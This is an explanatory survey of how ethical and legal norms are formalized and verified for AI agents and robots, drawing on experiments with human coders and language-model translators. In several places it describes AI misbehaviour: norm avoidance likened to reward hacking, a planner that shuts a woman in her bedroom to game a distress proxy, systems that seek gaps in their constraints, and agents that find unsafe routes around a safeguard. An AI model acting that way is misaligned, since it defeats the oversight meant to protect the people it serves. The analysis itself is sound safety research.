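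They tested the supervisor on Pac-Man, in which the player can sometimes eat ghosts for extra points. A "vegan" Pac-Man may not eat any ghosts, and a "vegetarian" one may not eat the blue ghost. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) compares this supervisor with one that expresses norms as weak constraints, which a solver tries to satisfy but can break for a penalty. The agent trained on 250 games, and the supervision was tested on 1,000 more. The norms in this comparison also forbid Pac-Man to stop where a ghost could walk into him, since he would then eat it.

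*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) starts from a more abstract norm, that Pac-Man must always be benevolent. The game has no variable for benevolence, so further rules must connect it to moves on the board. Under one rule, Pac-Man is not benevolent if he eats a person, and others define what counts as eating the ghost. Eating the single ghost in this simplified version is worth 200 points, so the norm conflicts with what the agent would otherwise learn to do.

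A supervisor can check moves during play or guide the agent while it learns. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes Neufeld's guided agent, which estimates both the future reward and the future violations for each action. It discards actions with too many expected violations, then chooses the remaining action with the highest expected reward. Subtracting a penalty from the reward would be simpler, but a large enough reward could then outweigh any violation.

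The supervisor in Alcaraz's own system uses a different kind of logic. It takes arguments about whether a norm applies from models of several stakeholders, such as a taxi company and the police, and works out which ones hold after counterarguments are considered. In one example, a taxi can stop on the road for a customer, with an expected reward of 100, or drive on to a nearby parking spot at 30, 50 or 70 km/h, with expected rewards of 40, 60 and 80. Taxis are usually exempt from the rule against stopping on the road, but an argument from the police model removes that exemption when there is parking nearby. Stopping and driving at 70 km/h would each cause one violation, so the taxi drives at 50 km/h.

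Alcaraz tested the system on a grid of 100 squares with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Over two million training steps, which took about ten minutes, the agent learned to avoid violations while earning close to the best possible reward. This is encouraging, but the grid is tiny and the agent could reach its goal without breaking any norm, so the experiment shows little about how it handles real dilemmas. When every action leads to a violation, the agent still acts, and in the basic version it minimizes the number of violations. It therefore treats speeding twice as worse than driving on the pavement once, unless someone adds weights or a ranking.

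A variant lets the agent tolerate some expected violations. Suppose that action a has no expected violations and a reward of 10, action b has one expected violation and a reward of 20, and action c has 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15. The strict agent chooses a, while an agent with a tolerance of 0.3 expected violations chooses c. The tolerance makes the agent less sensitive to small errors in its estimates, but it also lets the agent accept a limited risk of violation for more reward.

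A learning agent can also exploit exceptions. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, if a taxi may speed when its passenger is late, it could learn to drive slowly until the passenger is late. Every step might comply with the norms, even though the delay defeats the purpose of the exception.

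This guarantee is weaker than the one for the aircraft. A supervised learner avoids violations to the extent that its estimates are accurate and its supervisor recognizes violations. Alcaraz leaves formal guarantees to future work.

### Who checks the ranking?

All these methods put much of the ethical judgement into a ranking that the proof assumes. In Drechsler and Plump's description of the aircraft result, the agent selects the most ethical plan "according to a specified policy". *Formal verification of moral values in MAS* similarly derives provable properties from a rule that ranks conflicting moral rules. An agent that satisfies these properties follows the ranking rule, whether or not that rule is good.

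In Dennis and colleagues' runway scenario, the text gives damage to the unmanned aircraft a rank of 1 and a collision with the manned aircraft a rank of 4, but the program code printed with it has the four ranks in reverse order. This is probably a misprint. But an agent that used the reversed ranks with the paper's own definition would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, and a proof that it had chosen the least unethical plan would still succeed.

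In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) discuss an earlier robot that ranked its actions by Asimov's three laws. Model checking showed that the robot broke the third law, which requires it to protect itself, only when every alternative broke the first or second. They note that this confirmed the program followed the chosen preferences, but not that those preferences matched the values of the people affected.

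The usual reply is that a written ranking can at least be disputed. Someone who thinks a car should minimize impact speed before blame can point to the two rules and ask to swap them, which is much harder when the priority is encoded in the weights of a neural network. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make the important choices, and that national or global regulations should set the rankings concerning safety and liability after public debate. They estimate that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. They regard the position of every group as open to discussion except human safety, which ranks first.

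People can approve an explicit specification without seeing what follows from it. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a smart home that was supposed to evacuate people during a fire. At night, it had to turn on the lights so that they could find their way out. The developers gave the lights a value of −1 for the electricity they used and people's safety a value of +10, and applied the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad means to achieve a good end. The lights' negative value made them a bad means, so the house did not evacuate anyone.

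In the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher publish, the plan fails in two further ways. The principle forbids intending anything with a negative value, but the house intends the lights to be on, which has a negative value. The principle also requires at least one intended effect to have a positive value, but the only other intended effect listed is that people leave the house, and the model assigns no value to that. The developers couldn't agree on a solution, though Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. That would fix the first two problems, but the plan would still have no intended effect with a positive value unless someone also gave leaving the house a positive value or listed safety as an intended effect.

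Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend a second kind of check, in which people describe scenarios with a known right answer and test whether the system reaches it. For the smart home, the property was that it always evacuates during a fire, day or night. This check can expose a bad specification even when everyone has approved it. People can't use it to decide whether the car should minimize impact speed or blame, because they have to agree on the right answer before they can write the test.

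## How faithful translations have proved in experiments

Dennis and Fisher's test for the smart home worked because everyone agreed that the house should evacuate people during a fire. But people who accept the same wording can still turn it into different formal conditions. A few researchers have measured these differences by giving several people the same legal text and comparing the programs or rules they wrote.

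### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

Few prohibitions seem easier to formalize than a speed limit. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of one. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They had two weeks to write programs that compared the recorded speeds of a Toyota Prius with the limits along its route and issued mock tickets. Some students had to implement "the letter of the law", while others worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed.

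All the students worked independently with data from the same hour-long commute, but the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post about the experiment. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) attributes the variation to the programmers' assumptions, such as whether to follow the letter of the law or its intent.

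A hypothetical drive shows how such assumptions could produce that range. Suppose the limit is 55 mph and the sensor records the speed once a second. The car exceeds the limit on three hills, for 40 seconds at 57 mph, 60 seconds at 59 mph and 20 seconds at 63 mph.

| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 55 mph | 120 |
| Every unbroken stretch above 55 mph | 3 |
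| Every unbroken stretch above 60 mph, a tolerance of 5 mph | 1 |
| Every unbroken stretch above 65 mph, a tolerance of 10 mph | 0 |

If the sensor took ten readings a second, the program in the top row would issue 1,200 tickets for the same drive, and the other programs would each issue the same number as before.

Only some of this spread matters for verification. The programs that issue 120 tickets and three tickets both classify the drive as a violation, so they correspond to the same safety property, G ¬(speed > 55), and differ only in how many offences they count. A tolerance changes the property, because it changes which drives comply. Some of the students' programs issued no tickets, so the students disagreed about the prohibition as well as the counting.

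Programmers have reasons to include a tolerance. During the real commute, the car exceeded the limit on hills even with the cruise control set to the limit. Ars Technica notes that most police officers allow 5 to 10 mph over the limit before they consider a ticket, and some students found that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would. The same four researchers later argued that legislators wrote such laws with "implicit assumptions of leniency and discretion" (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*). They also mention that red-light cameras often have a built-in grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which someone had to choose, like the care robot's four minutes.

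Lawyers would also separate two decisions that the students had to make together. Van Binsbergen and colleagues distinguish interpretation, which settles what a norm means, from qualification, which settles what the facts of a case are. Deciding whether the limit includes a tolerance is interpretation, while deciding whether a reading of 56 mph shows that the car was travelling at that speed is qualification. People can dispute both, and a program can assess a case unambiguously only after someone has settled them.

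A reviewed specification should fix many of them in advance, and Shay and colleagues recommended writing one and testing the software rigorously. But neither Ars Technica nor the Oxford Uehiro Centre breaks down the tickets by group, so their accounts don't show how much the specification helped. Drafting a law for automatic enforcement doesn't guarantee agreement either. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines a road transport regulation and finds that such laws can be ambiguous.

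### Three coders and the Copyright Act

The students had no legal training, which might explain some of the disagreement. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) studied three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together on a coding project. The assistants translated parts of Australia's Copyright Act into Turnip, a programming language based on defeasible deontic logic, in which exceptions can override general rules. A coder first defines terms, most of them statements that are true or false, and then combines them into if-then rules.

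In the first week, each coder worked alone on four exceptions that let people use copyrighted works for purposes such as study, criticism or parody. They met for two hours at the start of the second week and drafted a shared list of key terms. Each then worked alone on three other sections, which deal with what copyright covers and what infringes it.

Witt and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of terms or rules that two coders had in common by the average number the two had written. They measured it first on the files as submitted, then again after cleaning them up, for example by standardizing capitals and verb tenses, removing words such as "the" and repairing rules that the software couldn't run.

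| Average agreement between two coders | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The paper's table shows that the figures in the top row measure agreement on terms, although its introduction presents them as agreement on rules. The difference is important because, even after the meeting, one pair of coders had only about one submitted rule in common, and the other two pairs had none.

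Cleaning alone raised the agreement on terms in the first week from about 4% to about 40%, so much of the disagreement was in spelling and style. The effect of the meeting is harder to judge, because agreement on terms was bound to rise once the coders had a common list to copy from, and two rules can match only if their terms do. The coders also translated different sections in the two weeks, and the second set may have been easier to translate consistently. With three participants, the study is better evidence of the ways coders differ than of the size of those differences.

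The coders differed in how finely they divided the text. For the exception covering research or study, one coder wrote a single term for the purpose, and another wrote eight, including separate terms for a work produced for a course of study and a work produced by a lecturer. Another difference was only in form. "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two, and the two versions count as a disagreement when the text is compared.

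Encodings that seem to differ only in form can produce different outcomes. One provision gives the owner of copyright in a literary, musical or dramatic work, "other than a computer program", the exclusive right to rent out sound recordings of it commercially. One coder made "not a computer program" a condition of the right. Another wrote a general rule granting the right and a stronger rule withdrawing it for computer programs. Witt and colleagues describe both versions as technically sound. By their account of the logic, though, a rule applies only when all its conditions have been established. The two versions agree when the record is complete, but if the record for a song doesn't show whether it is a computer program, only the version with the exception grants the right. The care robot's original rule had a similar problem, since the unconscious woman's missing answer counted as a refusal.

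Coders can also agree on an encoding that is wrong. Witt and colleagues therefore added a step they call legal alignment, in which people compare the code with the meaning that courts give the statute. Because courts make the final decision on what a statute means, the researchers could not say definitively whether any coder's rules were correct. To show the danger of consistent error, they cite Australia's "robodebt" system, which applied encoded legal errors so widely that the government raised hundreds of thousands of false welfare debts. The resulting class action settled for more than A$1.8 billion.

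### One norm, two formulas

The care robot's rule "never move the tray without having asked first" shows how two careful translators can differ. Suppose the state includes two variables. The variable asked_before becomes true the first time the robot asks and stays true. The variable asked_this_time becomes true when the robot asks and false again when the tray stops. Two plausible formulas are:

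- A: G (moving → asked_before)
- B: G (moving → asked_this_time)

The following run separates them:

| State | What happens | asked_before | asked_this_time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot asks | true | true |
| 2 | The tray moves | true | true |
| 3 | The tray stops | true | false |
| 4 | The tray moves again | true | false |

Formula A allows the run, while formula B rejects it at the fourth state. A second question might only annoy the woman if the robot brings soup and then bread during the same meal, but the first question hardly counts if state 4 comes a week later. The English rule doesn't specify whether the robot must ask again. Both formulas are safety properties, so a model checker could prove either one, and either way the engineers could report that the robot never moves its tray without having asked first.

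### Translation by language models

Engineers can now ask a language model to do the translating. A typical process has four steps:

1. Give the model the text of the norm and a list of the variables it may use, such as moving and asked_before.
2. Have the model produce a candidate formula.
3. Run automatic checks on the formula, starting with whether it is well formed.
4. Have a person compare the formula with the norm, correct the wording, the variables or the formula, and repeat the process if necessary.

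The list of variables serves the same purpose as the coders' shared list of terms. Without it, two runs of the same model could name the same thing differently, and a program couldn't compare the results.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the behaviour of language-model agents, and concludes that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning. The translations were usually well-formed, so a syntax check, the easiest automatic check to run, would have accepted many of the wrong ones.

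These percentages come from a single benchmark, and describing a planning problem is a different task from writing a prohibition in temporal logic. The review covers work published since 2022, and language models have improved quickly, so the best current models may well do much better. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty, so further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. The gap between form and meaning is better evidence than the exact numbers, and it is why they warn of false assurance, in which a proof succeeds for a formula that doesn't express the requirement.

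Some legislative drafters are similarly cautious. A report to Jersey's parliament (States Assembly, 2026) calls language models unreliable when used on their own to work out how legislation applies to particular facts, although the drafters found other uses for them.

An accuracy figure means little until one knows what it measures. A formula may parse, it may be equivalent to a reference formula that an expert wrote, or it may classify new cases as the people behind the norm would. Suppose the expert's reference for the tray rule is formula B, and the people who wrote the rule took for granted that the tray stays still if the woman answers "no". Let agreed_this_time be true from the moment she says "yes" until the tray next stops. Four candidates then score as follows:

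| Candidate formula | Parses | Equivalent to B | Stops the tray after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| G (moving → asked_this_time | No, a bracket is missing | – | – |
| F (moving → asked_this_time) | Yes | No | No |
| G ¬(moving ∧ ¬asked_this_time) | Yes | Yes | No |
| G (moving → agreed_this_time) | Yes | No | Yes |

The candidate in the third row has the same meaning as B but different symbols, so a text comparison would wrongly mark it as an error. The formula in the last row is the only one that does what the rule's drafters wanted, but a benchmark based on the reference would mark it wrong. Reference formulas are still useful because a program can compare thousands of answers with them with little effort. But the accuracy of the score depends on how well the expert who wrote the reference understood the norm.

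Small error rates also add up over a set of rules. The care robot that Feng and colleagues studied had 39 rules. If a model translated each correctly with 95% probability, and its errors were independent, the chance that all 39 were correct would be about 14%. Otherwise, someone would have to find the few faulty rules among them.

### Testing a translation

One common test is to translate the formula back into words and ask whoever wrote the norm whether the result is right. This works well for gross errors, such as the formula with F, which becomes "at some moment, if the tray is moving, the robot has asked". Most people would notice that this is odd. The test is poor at exposing ambiguity, because formulas A and B could both come back as "whenever the tray moves, the robot has asked first", and the norm's writer would approve either. If the model that wrote the formula also translates it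 back and still has the original rule in its context, it may repeat that rule instead of describing the formula. Using a separate translator that is given only the formula avoids this problem.

People can also label example traces as acceptable or not without seeing the formula, and a program then checks whether the formula gives the same answers. This comes closest to measuring faithfulness, but the result depends on which traces people see. A and B both accept a trace in which the robot asks once and moves the tray once, and both reject one in which it moves the tray without ever asking. A thousand such traces would give both formulas a perfect score, because only a second movement without a second question distinguishes them. To test a liveness property such as "the robot eventually mops up the spill", people also have to judge an endless loop in which it never does.

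A triviality check tests whether a formula holds for reasons unrelated to the norm. If the tray starts out still, F (moving → asked_this_time) is true in the first state of every run, whatever the robot does later. The same check would have caught the tautology in Priya and Rao's loan example. In a second version, which tests the system as well as the formula, an engineer replaces asked_this_time in formula B with "false" and runs the model checker again. If the property still holds, the tray never moves, and the proof doesn't show whether the robot asks. Both A and B pass these checks for a robot that uses its tray, so a nontrivial formula can still be the wrong one.

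The most informative automatic test may be an equivalence check between independent translations, in which a program searches for a trace that satisfies one formula and violates the other. For A and B, it could return the four-state run above. The author could then decide, without reading temporal logic, whether the robot must ask again before it moves the tray a second time. The test also produces the unusual traces that people tend to leave out when they choose examples themselves.

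An equivalence check can't find a mistake that every translator has made. Formulas A and B both let the tray move after the woman has said "no", so no trace on which they differ will reveal that omission. Two copies of the same language model, or two engineers from the same team, are especially likely to overlook the same thing. Independent translators also need a shared list of variables before a program can compare their formulas, and that list may be wrong. If it includes asked_this_time but not agreed_this_time, nobody who keeps to it can write the right formula, though the translators may all agree. The meeting in Witt and colleagues' experiment carries the same risk, since a shared list makes agreement easier whether or not its terms are right.

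### From speed limits to "do no harm"

These results apply most directly to the detailed rules that people derive from a principle. "Call for help within four minutes of a fall" resembles a speed limit because it sets a number that can be checked with a clock and a sensor. Engineers who translate it should expect the kinds of disagreement that the West Point students had. They might differ on whether two falls in one minute start one four-minute period or two, or whether a call that fails to connect satisfies the rule.

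Neither experiment tested the step from "do no harm" to the four-minute rule, which is much less constrained. Shay's programmers at least shared a quantity to measure, and Witt's coders had a statute and a body of case law. Translators of "do no harm" would first have to choose which effects count as harm and what to compare them with. Lindner's four principles, each applied with or without temporary harm, give eight specifications for the robot that pinches the sleeping man. Independent translators would probably agree no more often on this than on the Copyright Act, but this is an inference, and the 38.72% figure is not an estimate for ethical principles.

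A broad principle also lacks a detailed text against which to check a translation. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, found that people can hold someone culpable who has not technically broken the letter of a law. So even for a statute, a formula that matches the text exactly may classify some cases differently from ordinary people. "Do no harm" is only three words long, so a test of faithfulness to it has to rely almost entirely on people's judgments about cases.

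Disagreement between judges limits how high a translation can score. Suppose two people label the same runs as harmful or harmless and agree on 80% of them. On each of the other runs, any formula must agree with one person and disagree with the other, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 90%. A score of 88% is close to the best possible with these judges, but it would leave clear room for improvement if the judges always agreed. Anyone reporting a translation's faithfulness should also report how often the judges agreed.

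It also matters whether judges assess single actions or whole tasks. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that use software tools to carry out transactions. A safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is one study in a narrow domain, but it shows how far apart the two scores can be. A person who tells a care robot to "do no harm" presumably cares about the outcome of the whole task, so judges who assess each action separately could approve every step of a run that she would call harmful.

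## Whether a formal property can keep a principle's meaning

Suppose a care robot's makers test a formal property on a thousand runs that people have labelled, and it gives the right answer every time. They might then make any of three claims:

- The property agrees with "do no harm" on the cases people have examined.
- It also agrees on cases that nobody has foreseen.
- It permits and forbids runs for the same reasons as the principle.

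The labelled runs support the first claim to the extent that the labellers agree. Supporting the second requires an argument about runs outside the sample. The third can't be true of a property on its own, because a property is a set of traces and contains no reasons.

Losing the reasons for a rule matters when a new situation arises. Suppose a robot must never enter a woman's bedroom at night, written G ¬(night ∧ in_bedroom). The robot's makers may have wanted to protect her privacy, or to keep her from tripping over the robot in the dark. If she calls from bed for a glass of water, the formula still keeps the robot out, even though the privacy reason no longer applies and the tripping reason suggests that the robot should come with its light on.

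### Open texture

In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave the name "open texture" to the way unforeseen cases can leave it unclear whether a general term applies. He imagined an animal that seemed to be a cat but later grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying. Nobody has decided whether such an animal is a cat, and no definition could anticipate every such surprise. He distinguished open texture from vagueness, because a term like "cat" may cause no trouble until a surprise occurs, while a vague term is already unclear in ordinary use. For example, people hesitate to call a small pile of sand a "heap", though someone could fix that by choosing a number of grains.

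The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart argued that whoever decides about the toy car has to weigh the quiet of the park against the children's enjoyment, a choice the rule's writers had not made. Lon Fuller replied with a case that fits the rule's wording but not its purpose: residents want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial.

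*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, calls "harm" a vague predicate because people disagree about edge cases. A stipulation can settle whether a light bump counts as harm. Open texture is harder to handle. Suppose an update lets the robot speak in the voice of the woman's late husband, and she starts spending her evenings talking to it. The people who wrote "do no harm" for a robot that carries trays had no view on this. Until someone decides whether this is harm, there is no verdict for the formula to match, so the second claim is neither true nor false here.

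The formula still classifies the run. If the state records only the tray and the woman's position, an evening with the husband's voice and an evening without it can produce the same trace, so every property over that model gives both the same verdict. Adding a variable for the voice would let a property distinguish these two runs, but the model could still omit other differences that nobody foresaw. Until those are added, the robot may do anything the prohibition doesn't mention.

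Statutes are open-textured too, and courts handle this by deciding new cases as they arise. Engineers can likewise revise a property after an unexpected case. But a court considers the toy car before settling what the rule means, whereas a robot applies its formula immediately, perhaps in thousands of homes, before anyone notices that the case is new.

### Stricter than the principle

One reply is that a formal property can be stricter than the principle and still ensure safety. If P is the set of runs the principle accepts and Q is the set of runs that satisfy the formal property, a perfect translation requires Q = P, but safety requires only that Q be contained in P. Dalrymple and colleagues call such conditions conservative, meaning sufficient for safety but not necessary. One of their examples is a requirement that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world.

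A park that admitted only people on foot would exclude every vehicle, including those not yet invented, without anyone having to define "vehicle". It would also exclude wheelchairs, prams and ambulances. The drawback of a conservative property is that it excludes the runs that belong to P but not to Q.

Banning more actions is a safe simplification only for harm that the robot itself causes. For the care robot, engineers could replace "never injure her by touching her" with "never touch her". They then don't have to specify how much force counts as an injury, but the robot can't steady her when she stumbles. If "do no harm" also covers harm the robot allows, a run in which it lets her fall satisfies the formal property (Q) but violates the principle (P), so the stricter ban is no longer conservative.

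Strict limits can cover some unforeseen cases. Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, suggests that systems shut themselves down whenever a measured feature of their surroundings goes outside tightly specified bounds. A robot that stopped on any unlisted voice setting would not need a judgment about the husband's voice. The method works only if someone has listed the right features and stopping is harmless at that moment.

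Dalrymple, who also writes as davidad, has proposed the most ambitious version of this reply. His *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022) put forward the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, which holds that some set of features that people can understand would, if satisfied, make existential safety very likely. Existential safety roughly means that humanity neither dies out nor permanently loses control of its future. *Safety First*, a discussion of the hypothesis, quotes his plan to specify the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, instead of "value".

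One candidate for these features is respect for boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the rest of the world. Davidad would formalize a boundary as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. If the state of the blanket is known, the outside gives no further information about the inside. *Safety First* quotes him as saying that a system based on boundaries could protect people from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* asks how the plan would let AI systems do household chores or write software that people run.

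The hypothesis replaces "do no harm" with the much narrower principle of not endangering humanity, which a robot can follow and still break someone's wrist. This leaves less meaning to preserve, but it also makes the hypothesis rely entirely on the second claim, because there are no past human extinctions to test the features against. In a note added in March 2024, davidad wrote that his later research programme, described below, had made the post largely outdated.

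Bajgar and Horenovsky, who propose constraining AI systems by negative human rights, also don't claim that their list is complete. They see a practical advantage in separating constraints from goals, because regulators could write one set of constraints for systems with many purposes, and engineers could reuse solutions that others have tested.

### When a capable system optimizes around a proxy

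Nobody can measure harm directly, so engineers choose a proxy. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may closely match people's judgments of harm in normal situations but diverge from them once a system optimizes the proxy. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose a robot must finish as many chores as possible while keeping the woman's recorded distress below 3. A microphone in the living room supplies the record. The numbers are invented:

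| Plan | Chores finished | Recorded distress | Actual distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work slowly and ask first | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Work quickly | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Rush and bump into her | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Shut her in the bedroom, then rush | 20 | 0 | 6 |

A planner that considers only the first three plans chooses to work quickly, and the proxy is perfectly accurate. A better planner also finds the fourth plan, which finishes the most chores and satisfies G (recorded_distress < 3). A proof that the robot obeys the formula is correct for both planners.

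A wider search makes such failures more likely even if the proxy rarely errs. Suppose 1 in 100 candidate plans is harmful, the harmful plans score best on the task, and the proxy wrongly passes 1 in 1,000 of them. One candidate in 100,000 is then both harmful and approved. A planner that draws 10 candidates at random has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding such a plan, but if it draws a million, it is almost certain to find one and will choose it.

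Dalrymple and colleagues try to relieve this pressure by requiring that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. The robot then gains nothing by reducing recorded distress from 2 to 0. But the pressure in the example comes from the chores, and it remains after the robot meets the constraint. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system is good at planning.

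Omohundro expected the same problem with the models behind a proof. He argued that a system with a motive to break its constraints would look for states that the model describes wrongly. He cited a study in which one virtual machine extracted a secret key from another on the same computer through side effects of their shared hardware, although the two were supposed to be separate. He therefore recommended both an external proof and goals that give the system no motive to break its constraints.

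In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad says that a proof is much harder for an AI system to game than a set of tests, because it has to cover every case. This is true of errors that the tests miss, but a proof doesn't rule out the bedroom plan, because that plan satisfies the formula in every case.

### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last two columns work out what each level implies for the word "harm":

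| Level | Specification | Where "harm" could appear | Who would fix its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nowhere | Nobody |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by their intuitions | In the judges' verdicts | The judges, case by case |
| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | As an ordinary word | The interpreting system |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | Nowhere, only specific conditions such as "tray moving near her" | The engineers who choose the conditions |
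| 4 | Logic that uses neural networks for some human concepts | As a symbol whose value a network supplies | The network, and the people who labelled its data |
| 5 | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | As a definition built from smaller parts | The AI that drafts it and the auditors |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | As a full explicit definition | The people who write it |
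| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | As part of that encoding | In principle, everyone |

The ranking measures safety rather than clarity, so a level 3 ban on moving the tray near the woman ranks below a level 4 ban on harm, although the meaning of the level 3 ban is obvious. The definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues is a step towards level 6, but someone still has to supply its defaults and utilities. Level 7 conflicts with open texture, because people can't encode a preference about the husband's voice before they have formed one.

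### When a network decides what counts as harm

At level 4, the formula can be as short as G ¬harmful. Engineers collect scenes, people label them, and a network learns to give each state s a score c(s). The engineers choose a threshold τ and define harmful as c(s) > τ. If verification succeeds, no reachable state in the model scores above τ, including states that no tester would have tried. This result is exact for the network's scores, but it applies to harm only to the extent that the scores track harm.

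The score depends on who labels the scenes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) show in *What Is AI Safety?* that AI safety researchers disagree about which harms matter. Many focus on catastrophes from future systems and treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. If people with these priorities labelled the scenes, the network might approve a robot that sold recordings of the woman's conversations.

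The network also gives a score to scenes unlike any in its training data. A park official faced with Hart's toy car can ask what the ban was for. The network's score for the husband's voice depends on its training on other scenes, which may have nothing to do with grief or dependence. The formula therefore always gives an answer in an unforeseen case, and that answer looks like a judgment about the case even though nobody has made one.

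Dalrymple and colleagues note that in reward learning, where a program infers people's preferences from data such as their behaviour, even unlimited data usually fits several different preferences. Suppose the woman always steps back when the tray moves. She may be afraid that it will hit her, or she may dislike the noise. Both explanations fit every observation until someone installs a quieter motor and sees whether she still steps back.

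One suggestion is to use several specifications at once, or a distribution over specifications, so that a plan doesn't depend on a single interpretation of harm. This helps less if the specifications rely on networks trained on the same labels, because those networks may share a mistake. Another suggestion is to define harm by how a group of wise people would judge the outcome. This provides a standard for unforeseen cases, but the world model then has to predict the judgment of a hypothetical group.

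### Specifying the whole system

Engineers can sometimes avoid a learned definition by specifying the whole system instead of its components. Dalrymple and colleagues attribute this advice to Seshia and colleagues' *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*. A car's vision component has no formal standard of correctness, because nobody can write a formula for which images show a pedestrian. But an engineer can express "the car never touches a pedestrian" in terms of positions in the world model. Vision errors then matter only if they bring the car too close to someone. Seshia and colleagues also propose ways to automatically derive what each component must guarantee for the whole car to be safe.

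This works well for collisions because contact between bodies is fairly easy to define, though whoever builds the world model must still decide whether a child in a toy car is a pedestrian. It helps less with "do not deceive", because a false belief has no position or speed. Even a specification of the whole system needs a definition of deception, which someone has to write or a network has to learn.

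### The dispute over guarantees for general-purpose AI

Omohundro's 2013 essay begins with "first, do no harm" but proposes much narrower constraints. An early system should run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down under specified conditions, and limit its own self-improvement so that these constraints still hold. Engineers can state these constraints precisely because none of them mentions harm. Omohundro thought constraints for systems operating freely in the world would be much harder to define, and that defining them would probably require the help of intelligent systems.

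He and the physicist Max Tegmark later proposed building up from simple verified devices to larger systems. Dalrymple and colleagues adopt several examples from that work, including DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens and AI hardware that works only in permitted places. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is to sell a drug without them. To show that proofs about learned systems are possible, he describes extracting a program for addition from a neural network and proving that it works for all numbers. He calls this a toy example. It is also unusually favourable, because mathematicians agree on what addition is.

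Dalrymple and colleagues argue for a general framework with a world model, a specification and a verifier. They use "safety" in a broader sense than Alpern and Schneider, and accept a bound on the probability of harm as well as a proof. They doubt that testing is enough for powerful systems, because users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release despite months of evaluation. In their view, the specification should express the risks that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.

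In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson gives five reasons to expect much less:

- Proofs apply to symbols, and the physical world only approximately matches them.
- The most serious threats are too complex to model.
- Nobody can collect enough data about the starting conditions.
- AI that could overcome these problems would arrive too late.
- A buyer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of her is the one in the proof.

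Most of these concern false assumptions about the world, but two of Dickson's examples concern meaning. Before anyone can prove that a chatbot never spreads misinformation, they must decide whether a genuine photograph counts when it misleads people because it is shown out of context. In his other example, about DNA, he argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating the 36 trillion cells of a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

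A reader objected that Dickson was attacking a stronger proposal than the paper's, which mentions machines that can't make "certain pathogens". The objection is right about this example, but Dickson also quotes a passage in which Dalrymple and colleagues hope to bound the risk of "harmful applications" of any sequence. The second goal preserves more of the principle's meaning, because it covers new pathogens that a list of banned sequences would miss. Engineers can check such a list, however, while nobody can yet compute whether a sequence is harmful. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk, also describes biological guarantees as far beyond current science. The speaker welcomes formally verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for research on the safety of general AI systems.

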